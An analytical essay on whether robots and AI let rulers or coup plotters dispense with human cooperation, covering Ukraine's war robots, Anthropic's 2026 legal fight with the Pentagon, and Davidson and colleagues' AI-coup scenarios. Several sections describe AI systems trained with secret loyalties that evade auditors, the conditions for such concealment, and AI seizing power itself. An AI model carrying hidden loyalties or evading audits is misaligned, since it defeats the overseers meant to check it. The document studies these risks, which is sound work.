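Robots need engineers, manufacturers and communications, any of which could fail a ruler or turn against one. Ukraine's experience shows how heavy this dependence is. UNIAN's *Не нові дрони, а сервіс* (2026) ("Not new drones but service") reports that one platoon commander received 40 to 50 different robot models, only one of which was ready to use on delivery. He wants suppliers to provide radios, training, repairs and analysis with the machines. Griessel's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (2026) explains that nearly 300 Ukrainian companies make about 550 types of ground robot, and that the lack of common standards makes them hard to use on a large scale.

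Engineers and suppliers can obstruct a ruler, but they are a weaker check than soldiers. If a company objects to what a government does and stops selling spare parts, the robots will break down over the following months, whereas Alpha's refusal took effect on the night it mattered. To have the same effect, someone at the company would have to be able to switch the robots off remotely, and a careful ruler would avoid buying machines that allow this. Cutting the robots' communications would be quicker than withholding parts, but a ruler usually controls the networks in their own country. Buying from many companies also protects a government against a refusal by any one of them. The standard parts that Ukrainian soldiers want would make robots easier to repair, but they could also make the army depend on fewer suppliers.

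Another objection is that a ruler cannot trust the machines themselves. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states rely on fear and on devotion to the nation or the party. An AI agent feels neither, so its "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in the human sense, and a government cannot jail it or threaten its family.

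This is true, but a ruler may not need robots to be loyal. Soldiers have their own reasons to disobey, which rulers try to outweigh with rewards, threats and ideology. A remote-controlled robot has no such reasons, so the ruler needs loyalty only from the people who control it. Alpha's men may have refused because they feared for their lives and reputations and because their consciences would not allow it. Robots that lack human feeling, as Veitch describes, would have had none of these motives.

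Veitch's argument is stronger where machines make their own decisions. He expects advanced AI to behave in ways its owners can neither predict nor correct, and notes that any state can be hacked. A soldier can ask who gave a strange order, but a machine that accepts any command with the right password will obey whoever has stolen it. Kulveit and colleagues' claim that AI systems will not challenge authority out of conviction also applies only to systems that are "successfully controlled". A ruler who replaces soldiers with autonomous machines trades the risk of refusal for the risk of malfunction or takeover, and nobody knows yet which is greater. Plotters who try to seize power with such forces face the same trade-off.

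### Crowds and armies

Russia and Ukraine both use drones and robots, and each attacks the other's. Ukraine's ground robots completed four times as many missions in October 2026 as in January, but its supplies did not necessarily improve fourfold, because part of the increase made up for trucks that could no longer use the roads. Ukraine claims to have hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, and says the losses force Russia to send troops and armoured vehicles on supply runs (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The General Staff's tally since 2022 is only 3,213, so either at least one of the counts is wrong or they measure different things.

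An unarmed crowd would not have drones like those that apparently stopped 28 robots near Lyman, so a ruler could use the same machines against it without caring whether another army had better ones. Using force against citizens therefore requires only a certain absolute level of capability. That level is low for shooting, which soldiers with rifles could do long before there were robots. With machines, a ruler could stop depending on soldiers, but that requires a much higher level, at which a small, carefully chosen staff can run a large force that makes arrests as well as kills.

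The crowd may also be armed. If citizens obtain drones, or if part of the army joins them with its equipment, as some tank crews did in Moscow, the ruler's machines will need to be better than theirs.

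## Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon: whether one supplier can withhold AI from a government

A company that objects to how a government uses its robots can stop selling spare parts, but the government may then buy from someone else. A similar dispute arose in February 2026, when Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, refused to let the US military use Claude for two purposes. The military turned to other suppliers and barred Anthropic from its contracts, and in December the two sides were still in court.

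### What each side wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had already relaxed its usual rules so that the department could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But the terms had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

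In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and powerful AI could combine these into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. Amodei argued that this surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, because he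 considered current AI too unreliable for them. He accepted that they might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to help with research to make them more reliable. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The government argued mainly that a company should not decide how the armed forces may use AI. Congress and the courts set the limits on what the armed forces may do, and an elected president commands them. On this view, an unelected company that forbids a lawful use takes part of that authority for itself. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the department call them in real time to ask for an exception, which a commander under attack could hardly do. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy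 Institute, a think tank that supports the government's position, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the armed forces cannot rely on a vital tool if its vendor reserves control over lawful uses. Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and that military decisions belong to the department.

The department also denied wanting either of the uses Anthropic had refused. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If all such surveillance were illegal, a clause limiting the department to lawful uses would already have prohibited it, and Anthropic's exception for surveillance would have added no restriction. The two sides disagreed in substance about surveillance only if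 some of it is legal, as Amodei says buying records is.

### The ban and the two court cases

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called these threats contradictory, because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

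Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the military, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed that deal's safeguards as "safety theater". He later apologised, in a statement from Anthropic, for a leaked internal post from that day. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in July that its defence contracts prohibit the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated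 decisions. On paper, the department accepted limits from OpenAI much like those it had rejected from Anthropic. The limits may differ in practice, since a ban on "mass domestic surveillance" adds little if the contract counts only surveillance that is already illegal.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled on 27 August that most of them were unlawful. The statute in her case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She did not question the department's freedom to choose another supplier.

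The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute in that case covers risks from "any person", which the majority took to include a supplier with no hostile intent. The majority also held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy. The two courts drew opposite conclusions about the government's motive from the same facts.

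The two courts also saw Claude's reliability differently. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Judge Lin considered what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version for national security work. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model after delivery. But the majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

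On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had announced no decision by early December. Until it rules, the department can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but Judge Lin's injunction still blocks the wider measures.

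### What a refusal withholds

Whether a supplier's refusal can stop a government depends on the best AI the government can get elsewhere. If a job has threshold T, the refusal prevents it only when

max(C₁, C₂, ..., Cₙ) < T,

where the Cs are the capabilities of every other system the government could use for the job.

Suppose the leading company's model scores 100 for capability, a rival company's 92, the best open-weight model 80 and older software 45, and the leader refuses to help. A job that requires 40 can go ahead with the older software. One that requires 70 can go ahead with the open-weight model, even if the rival company also refuses. A job that requires 95 has to wait, but if the rival's model improves by 2 points a month, it will be good enough in a month and a half.

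In a contest, the threshold rises as the opponent improves. Suppose the government wants to break into the networks of a foreign state whose AI stands at 95 and also improves by 2 points a month. The rival company's model stays 3 points behind for as long as both keep that pace, so the leader's refusal could deny the government an advantage indefinitely. A refusal can therefore decide a contest, whereas it only delays a job with a fixed threshold. Much domestic surveillance has a fixed threshold, so Anthropic was refusing where a refusal has the least effect. It was willing to help with foreign intelligence and cyber operations, where withholding the best model could have mattered much more.

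The delay may also come more from changing systems than from waiting for a better model. The department gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reports Amodei's view that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Rebuilding software, repeating security tests and learning how a new model behaves could easily take longer than a rival needs to catch up.

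Anthropic's two prohibitions on the Pentagon's use of Claude were contract terms, which the company could enforce only if it learned of a breach. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model it has delivered to the department, or see what users ask it. A government willing to break its promise could therefore have used the copies it already had for the prohibited purposes. Those copies would not get worse, so for years they would remain good enough for a job that needs only a fixed level of capability, but they would soon fall behind improving defences.

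Refusal can be expensive for the supplier. The agreement was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic feared that the government's measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Most of the threatened loss came from the attempt to separate Anthropic from its other customers. Anthropic could bear such a loss, and on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A company that sold mainly to the government might have given in.

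### Which jobs need the best model

The department's options vary by job. The table gives a judgement for each job because no public test compares the available systems on these tasks.

| Job | Rival company's model | Open-weight model | Older software | Effect of the leader's refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance at home | Enough | Probably enough | Enough to link records and match faces, but not to interpret messages well | Cost and delay |
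| Intelligence analysis and planning | Enough for most work | Enough for some of it | Enough for searching and mapping | Cost and delay |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Not reliable enough, on Amodei's account | Not reliable enough | Enough for narrow tasks, such as shooting down missiles | Small, since the leader's model is not reliable enough either |
| Finding flaws before another state repairs them | Enough only if it beats the defender's AI | Rarely enough, since the defender can use it too | Not enough | Possibly decisive |

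Surveillance depends mostly on data and scale. Suppose an agency has bought records on 260 million adults and uses a model to summarise 50,000 tokens (fragments of words) about each of them every month. At an invented price of $0.20 per million tokens, this costs one cent a person, or $2.6 million a month. At $5 per million, a plausible price for a better model, it costs $65 million a month. The agency might well choose the cheaper model even if the leading company were willing to help. The weaker model would make more mistakes, but in Sania and colleagues' comparison of six systems, governments did serious harm with software far from the frontier. The agency would also need access to the records, which no AI company can grant or refuse.

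The Pentagon's move to rival models is the best evidence of whether it needed Anthropic for ordinary military work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials said in September they were about to finish moving classified work off Anthropic's models. This suggests that the rival models were acceptable, though officials under orders to leave Anthropic would probably have accepted models somewhat worse than Anthropic's.

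Autonomous weapons are harder to judge because governments differ in how much reliability they require. If Amodei is right that no frontier model is reliable enough, a government with high standards has to wait whether or not Anthropic cooperates. One with lower standards could build autonomous weapons now, using another company's model or the specialised software that already guides some weapons.

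Cyber operations come closest to needing the best model. In April, while the designation was in force, senior White House officials discussed with Amodei how to work together on Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding software flaws. Judge Lin cites news reports indicating that the National Security Agency, part of the department, had begun to deploy it. In December Anthropic opened a later version, Mythos 5.2, to vetted cyber teams across the US public sector. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that some organisations in an earlier pilot found at least 129,000 verified flaws in four months. The consultancy Booz Allen says one of its analysts used the model to review eight live systems in 12 days, which had previously taken a larger team months.

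Those are the users' own figures, and Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many the users have fixed. Judge Lin took the talks over Mythos as a sign that the government did not regard Anthropic as a saboteur. Officials may simply have replaced Claude where other models would do and kept dealing with Anthropic where it might be ahead. But Anthropic wanted to supply Mythos for defence, so the episode does not show what would happen if it refused. The government could then try to compel it under the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth had threatened in February.

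### Terms for every supplier

When several companies can do a job, a government goes without only if all of them refuse. If five companies each had an independent 70% chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. In reality the decisions affect each other. One company's refusal may encourage the others, but it also makes the contract more valuable to whoever accepts, and the government's response to Anthropic gave the rest a reason to comply. Joint refusal cannot work if a published open-weight model is good enough for the job, because its developer cannot take back downloaded copies.

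Staff can put pressure on several companies at once. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their employers could adopt common contract terms against surveillance and autonomous weapons, although an agreement among competitors to withhold sales might raise problems under competition law. Hegseth's order of 9 January already sets an opposing common term, and a department that buys from all of them can insist on it more easily than rival companies can jointly resist it.

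The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it riskier for suppliers to refuse the government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that agencies could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. Companies could train models to refuse certain tasks, which would limit users even after delivery, but the court's majority treated the effects of Anthropic's training as part of the supply-chain risk.

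Legislation is more promising, because it limits the agency rather than the vendor. If Congress banned the purchase of Americans' records without a warrant, the ban would apply no matter which company's model an agency used, and even if it used an open-weight model or older software. It would answer both sides' main complaint, since elected officials would decide what is lawful and the law would catch up with the technology. Amodei says the purchases have already drawn opposition from both parties in Congress, and OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. But enforcing any law depends on someone discovering a breach and a court acting on it. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for about four years before a court found it unlawful, even though its victims received letters about their debts. Unlawful surveillance would be harder to discover, because people watched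 in secret are not notified.

Anthropic's limit on surveillance covers only Americans. Amodei supports the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so the company's terms would let an American agency analyse the messages of people in Berlin or Lagos on a scale that it may not apply to people in Chicago. This is hard to reconcile with his argument that AI-driven mass surveillance threatens fundamental liberties, which foreigners have too. The reason for the distinction is that a government can use surveillance at home to arrest its critics and win elections, while it has much less power over people abroad. But the United States could share what it collects with an allied government, which could use it against its own dissidents. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, by contrast, applies whatever the target's nationality. People outside the United States have to rely on their own governments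 and phone companies to keep American agencies out of their networks, and how well that works depends on whose AI is better.

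## Scenarios of a coup carried out with AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a head of state, a senior military officer or the head of an AI company could use AI to seize power with very few helpers, even in an established democracy. They wrote the paper for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Nobody has tried such a coup, so their case rests on argument and hypothetical scenarios. Some scenarios depend on having better AI than everyone else, while others need only AI that can do the work and a person with the authority to deploy it.

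### The AI these scenarios assume

Davidson and colleagues assume AI far beyond what existed when they published in April 2025. It surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion, hacking and public administration, and needs no more computing power than a human brain for the same work. It also controls robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. AI in late 2026 still falls short of this level, at least for physical work, as Ukraine's ground robots show.

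Such AI would be powerful partly because a company could run so many copies of it. Davidson and colleagues expect the largest AI company to be able to run about 10²³ operations a second by 2030, and they cite estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If each copy needed as much computation as a brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies. Each copy could work around the clock all year, nearly five times as many hours as the average American worker, so the company would have the equivalent of about 5 million to 50 billion workers.

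Davidson and colleagues conclude that an AI project could put far more labour into military research, hacking and planning than the whole world does today. This is clearly true at their highest estimates. At their lowest, the project would have 5 million AI workers, a quarter as many as the roughly 20 million people who now do research and development of any kind, although its leaders could assign all its workers to one task. Davidson and colleagues think the higher estimates are more likely because they expect AI to need less and less computing power for the same work.

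Many researchers and executives think AI of this kind could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. But in a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median forecast ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on the definition used. Weaker AI could still help with parts of a seizure of power.

### Obedience, exclusive access and concealment

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors: singular loyalty, exclusive access and secret loyalty. Singular loyalty does not require a lead in AI capability, because anyone with the authority to replace staff with obedient systems could do so as soon as the systems could do the jobs, even if another country had better ones.

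A ruler could acquire such systems without planning a coup. In one scenario, a military rushes to buy robot soldiers because tension with a rival is rising. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots will obey an illegal order. In another scenario, a popular president demands that AI throughout the executive branch put presidential directives first and only minimally check their legality. Officials resign in protest, but the courts let the plan go ahead.

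Exclusive access is a lead by definition. Davidson and colleagues say that if everyone had the same capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could keep it in check. They worry that few organisations will be able to stay at the frontier. When they wrote, the cost of training a frontier model was rising about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed to reach any given level of capability was falling about threefold a year. If a frontier model costs $1 billion to train today, one trained two years later would cost 2.5² times as much, or about $6.3 billion. Matching today's model would then take a ninth of the computing power, or about $110 million if the price of computing stayed the same. At these rates, fewer people over time could attempt a coup that requires a lead, while more could attempt one that requires only a fixed level of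 capability.

Some evidence points against this concentration. Davidson and colleagues found that more than twenty groups had trained very expensive models since 2020, compared with four in the previous two decades. But access can also narrow within a company. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 but did not release it until June, so its staff had the model months before the public. If AI took over the research, a company would no longer need to give most of its staff access, and a few executives might be the only people using its best model. They could also conceal how good it was.

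Secret loyalty requires an advantage over the people who check the systems. Davidson and colleagues don't claim that a hidden loyalty is inherently harder to find than to create. They fear that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they audit, or that the company will not let them see enough of the model and its training data. A simple formula shows how these two problems combine. If C is the developer's skill at concealment, A is the quality of the auditors' AI, and x is how much full access helps the auditors, a loyalty stays hidden when

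C > A + x.

Suppose C is 100, A is 90 and x is 20. The auditors find the loyalty because A + x is 110, which is more than C. If the company withholds its data, x falls to zero and the auditors miss the loyalty, although nobody's AI has changed. If the company's AI instead improves so much that C reaches 150, they miss it even with full access to the data.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits of fairly small models mostly missed a planted loyalty, while a check of the training data caught it. Auditors' access may therefore matter at least as much as the quality of their AI, although the planted loyalty was far simpler than the flexible kind that Davidson and colleagues have in mind.

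### Routes through the army and through the law

Davidson and colleagues argue that plotters with fully autonomous weapons would not need to win over soldiers, and they describe several ways to gain control of such weapons. They also describe *backsliding*, in which leaders, often elected ones, gradually dismantle the checks on their own power. The table shows whose AI the plotter's AI would have to beat in each case.

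| Route | Source of the force | Whose AI the plotter must beat |
|---|---|---|
| Forces that openly obey one leader | The state's own autonomous weapons | Nobody's, if the leader already has command |
| Forces with a secret loyalty | The state's own autonomous weapons | The auditors' |
| Hacking | The state's own autonomous weapons | That of the people defending military networks |
| New weapons built for the purpose | AI-run research and factories | That of the state's existing forces |
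| Backsliding | Courts, police and ministries that still function | Nobody's for much of it, though better advice than the opposition's would help |

AI could help with democratic backsliding. A government that replaced officials with loyal software would become better at surveillance, censorship, propaganda and action against opponents. AI could also advise on which alliances to make and which gaps in the constitution to exploit. Strikes and civil disobedience might have less effect, because AI could do the strikers' jobs. Mature technology is enough for much of the surveillance, so only the advice seems to need unusually good AI. Davidson and colleagues are unsure how far AI will surpass people at politics.

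Salvaggio (2025) argues in *Anatomy of an AI Coup* that the AI may not have to work. He wrote in February 2025 that a coup was under way in Washington, "cubicle by cubicle", as DOGE moved to automate federal agencies. He argues that officials who want to remove a workforce or escape oversight only have to claim that AI can do the job, because the debate then shifts from whether to remove the workforce to how the software will work. If he is right, the AI only has to be capable enough to make the claim believable, and the poor quality of DOGE's contract tool at Veterans Affairs would not have been an obstacle. But whether this was a coup depends on whether the executive illegally took powers that belong to Congress, such as control of the budget. Weakening an agency with bad software can do great harm without meeting that test.

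The routes also differ in how reliable the AI has to be. Plotters who move against a government in a single night have far less room for error than the ministers behind Robodebt, because failure may mean prison or death. If their plan depends on five independent systems that each work 90% of the time, the chance that all five work is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Raising that chance to 95% requires each system to work 99% of the time. A president who weakens the courts over several years can correct mistakes along the way, so second-rate AI may be good enough.

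Plotters would also have to trust the AI. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the online forum LessWrong about the Forethought study, argued that anyone who seizes power with AI would make it very easy for AI with its own goals to seize power instead, because they could not easily use people to control the AI at the same time. Davidson and colleagues accept that such a coup might last only until the AI took over. This risk should deter a careful plotter, but it will not deter one who wrongly believes the AI is loyal.

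Davidson and colleagues leave some routes out of their analysis without judging how plausible they are. In one, a company never breaks the law but grows until it controls most of a country's resources. If a company that accounts for 1% of the economy grew by 50% a year while everything else grew by 3%, it would reach half the economy in about 12 years. It would have to keep a lead over its rivals throughout that time, because its growth would slow if they could offer the same AI workers.

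### The scenario of Dr Reeves

Davidson and colleagues combine all three risk factors in a story set in 2030. The US government merges frontier AI development and computing power into a single programme, Project Prometheus, and gives its head, Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Once the project has AI that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He begins to fear that the Pentagon will turn the technology into weapons. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him, and his AI workforce carries out the plan.

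Outside testers find nothing, because the project is far ahead of every other developer. The armed forces buy drones, tanks and communication networks that depend on its systems. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state, and the generals cannot override the robots' orders.

The political decision to create a single project gives Reeves his lead before he has done anything wrong. He does not need that lead to replace his researchers, since the head of a project with a dozen equal competitors could do the same with enough authority and AI that was good enough at research. He may not need the adviser either, because a worried and ambitious official could think of disloyal weapons without superhuman help. But he does need the lead to get through the security tests. A second developer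 with AI of similar quality and access to the project's training data might have found the hidden loyalty before the army bought any tanks.

The lead also matters when the armed forces choose their supplier. Because no other developer comes close, they rely entirely on Prometheus, and the same hidden loyalty is in their vehicles and in the networks their officers would use to respond. Once Reeves's robots reach the White House, the size of his AI's lead no longer matters. The robots only have to overcome the people guarding the building, and no other force can stop them.

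The story is less convincing about the people around Reeves. Davidson and colleagues have human researchers replaced gradually, but no colleague warns Congress and no general insists on a weapon from another source. Centralisation would make either action less likely without ruling it out. The story illustrates how the risks could combine, but it cannot show how probable that is.

### How large a four-month lead could become

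Reeves's lead is so large partly because his AI improves itself. Davidson and colleagues cite a study in which Davidson estimated a 40% chance that AI would make three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, within four months of the full automation of AI research. The estimate counts only progress from better software, not from more or better chips. About three years separated GPT-2, which could write a few plausible paragraphs, from ChatGPT.

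Suppose one company automates its research four months before its closest rival. At the usual pace, it would be four months of progress ahead when the rival automated. In the fast case, it would have made 36 months of progress by then. If the rival then sped up just as much, it would reach that level four months later, so the leader would have to use its advantage before then or find a way to prolong it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that it might extend its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or even sabotaging them.

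The estimate gives a 60% chance of slower progress than this. It also depends on how far software can improve before reaching a limit, which nobody knows. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models the same speed-up, and its author agreed in an online discussion that the uncertainty about this limit is far larger than the model allows. The author accepted that a wider range for the limit would make very dramatic speed-ups more likely. A range that was wider in both directions would also make small ones more likely.

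Events since April 2025 have not tested the estimate, because no company claims to have fully automated its research. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that superintelligence was arriving but still described automated AI research as something forthcoming models could do, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Until research is automated, a lead of a few months gives a company about the same advantage as it did in 2025. It may let the company find a software flaw first, but it probably won't let it hide disloyal weapons from a government.

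### A president and a chief executive

Unlike the chief executive of the company with the best AI, a president whose government uses AI two years behind already has much of what a seizure of power requires, including command of the army, a police force, the right to appoint officials and some claim to be obeyed. The president's AI only has to make it harder for soldiers and officials to refuse orders. Even if it is far from the frontier, it can draft decrees, search records and work through lists of opponents. It cannot replace an army until robots are good enough, but the president can use such robots as soon as an ordinary supplier sells them.

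The executive has no army and no legal power over anyone outside the company. To take control of a state, the executive would have to put disloyal systems into the state's forces, break into its existing systems or build new ones, and the government would resist any of these if it noticed. The executive's AI must therefore be better than the AI used by the government's auditors, network defenders or weapons designers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that a single company, individual or country could use powerful AI to impose its interests on others, according to Rai, in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*.

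The executive does have an advantage inside the company. *AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes executives from other insiders who might tamper with a model, because senior leaders can often override security controls and face weaker institutional constraints. An engineer's request for unusual access to a model attracts attention, and the chief executive may be the person who approves it. A head of state with the best AI would combine both positions, as Reeves nearly does from the start, and would have the least need to rely on anyone else.

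### Which safeguards stop whom

Davidson and colleagues recommend many safeguards, but no single one works well against both would-be rulers.

| Safeguard | Against the president | Against the executive |
|---|---|---|
| Giving legislators, auditors, staff and rival parties the best AI | Some help, since opponents can spot legal manoeuvres sooner | Strong, since it removes the lead |
| Buying military AI from several developers | Weak if every developer's systems obey the president | Strong if the other systems would resist |
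| Audits for hidden loyalties | Little help, since the loyalty is open | Strong if the auditors have good AI and full access |
| Rules that AI must refuse illegal orders | Strong if the president cannot change them | Weak unless outsiders can check that the systems follow them |
| Dividing command of autonomous weapons among many people | Strong | Weak, since secretly loyal systems can ignore their commanders |

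Rules on when AI should obey orders are the most important safeguard against a coup by the president, but they are hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities may disagree about what is legal. If the AI follows the intentions of the people who wrote its rules, they gain hidden power. If it follows a committee, the committee could stage the coup. If it relies on its own reading of the rules, someone may find a loophole. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing the rules in advance against a vast range of unusual cases, which would reduce the problem but not solve it.

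They also suggest, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could deal with a domestic uprising. Soldiers could then still refuse, as the Alpha unit did in Moscow in 1991. Outsiders could also check this ban more easily than a general duty to obey the law, because a single shot at a citizen would break it. However, a president could call the protesters foreign agents, and robots could still surround a parliament without shooting.

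Buying autonomous weapons from several suppliers gives a state only limited protection against a coup by one of them. If four suppliers each developed the AI for a quarter of the force, one that corrupted its own systems would control that quarter. This may be enough for a coup, because plotters have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene, and the other systems may have no orders to fight back. If the suppliers all use AI from the same developer, that developer could corrupt every weapon.

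Having several AI suppliers can even help a president carry out a coup. Davidson and colleagues advise developers to forbid coups in their terms of service for government customers, but a government can drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. A sole supplier could betray the government, but it could also refuse an illegal request, and the government would have no other supplier to turn to. Legal rules that bind every supplier would let the government keep several as protection against a disloyal company, while preventing the president from choosing the most compliant one.

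Sharing access to AI could also help terrorists and hostile states. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend different rules for different capabilities. They would make strategic advice public wherever possible, share AI research tools with auditors and many employees, and give hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems. They would not share military capabilities widely but would have several government bodies oversee them. They think the worst arrangement is for one actor alone to have a dangerous capability. Denying a capability to everybody is safe only if nobody can get round the restrictions, because a person who did so alone would be the only one able to use it.

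Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to a coup. They answer that one person could not remove all of them, and that leaders may never consider a coup without a clear opportunity. They also argue that powerful people who do not know which of them will gain the most power have good reason to protect themselves from each other. This is persuasive as long as the race is close. A company with a three-year lead would know its position, so the rules would have to be in force before any company gained such a lead.

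### Hacking after Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Some writers on AI governance argued that the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws made hacking a more plausible part of a coup, because disrupting important systems at a critical moment would take fewer people and less expertise. They expected other companies' models, and eventually open-weight ones, to catch up.

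Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave early access to organisations that run widely used software and infrastructure, including Apple, Google, Amazon Web Services and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. This resembles the advice Davidson and colleagues gave a year earlier, though they prioritised AI developers' own systems and the military. The programme reduced the danger that attackers would get ahead of defenders, but Anthropic chose its first partners by its own criteria, without any public rule on who deserved protection.

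Coup plotters who hack a network need an advantage over its defenders, who may be far behind the AI frontier. If a ministry never patches its systems, an old open-weight model may be enough to break in. Once such models spread, any group can have this advantage over a careless government. But if a government has already used the best AI to find and fix its vulnerabilities, even the newest model might find very little.

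It is much less clear that software could take over a state without physical force. Hacking could give plotters control of an army only if that army already relied on autonomous weapons, and armies still consist mostly of human soldiers. A battalion that loses its communications still has its rifles, and its officers can still decide whom to support. Power cuts and false messages could delay loyal forces, but plotters would need armed supporters to make use of the delay. At present, AI hacking could strengthen a conventional coup by people who already have some troops, but an executive with no soldiers would have to wait for armies to automate.

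### Whether poorer states would come first

Other commentators argued in 2026 that coups of this kind would start in countries that use frontier AI but do not produce it. Weak courts and regulators there could do less to stop one, and a foreign developer might obey its home country's laws while a faction abroad used its model in a coup. Anthropic's limit on surveillance, for example, applied only within the United States. A foreign government or company might also help a faction in return for minerals, access to a market or political support.

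There are precedents for outside involvement. The United Fruit Company lobbied Washington against the Guatemalan government that had taken some of its land, and in 1954 the CIA organised the government's overthrow. More recently, Huawei technicians reportedly helped officials in Uganda and Zambia to track opposition politicians, which Huawei denied. The reported help required only mature surveillance technology and went to governments already in power.

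Past coups also give some support to the argument. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have been rare in stable democracies and more common in states that mix democracy with autocracy. A faction in such a state could have a large lead over its local opponents even if its AI were ordinary by Californian standards. But armies in poorer countries are unlikely to be the first to replace their soldiers with robots, so coups that depend on autonomous weapons should come later there. If AI-assisted coups start in poorer states, they will more probably happen through democratic backsliding or the use of AI in a conventional plot.

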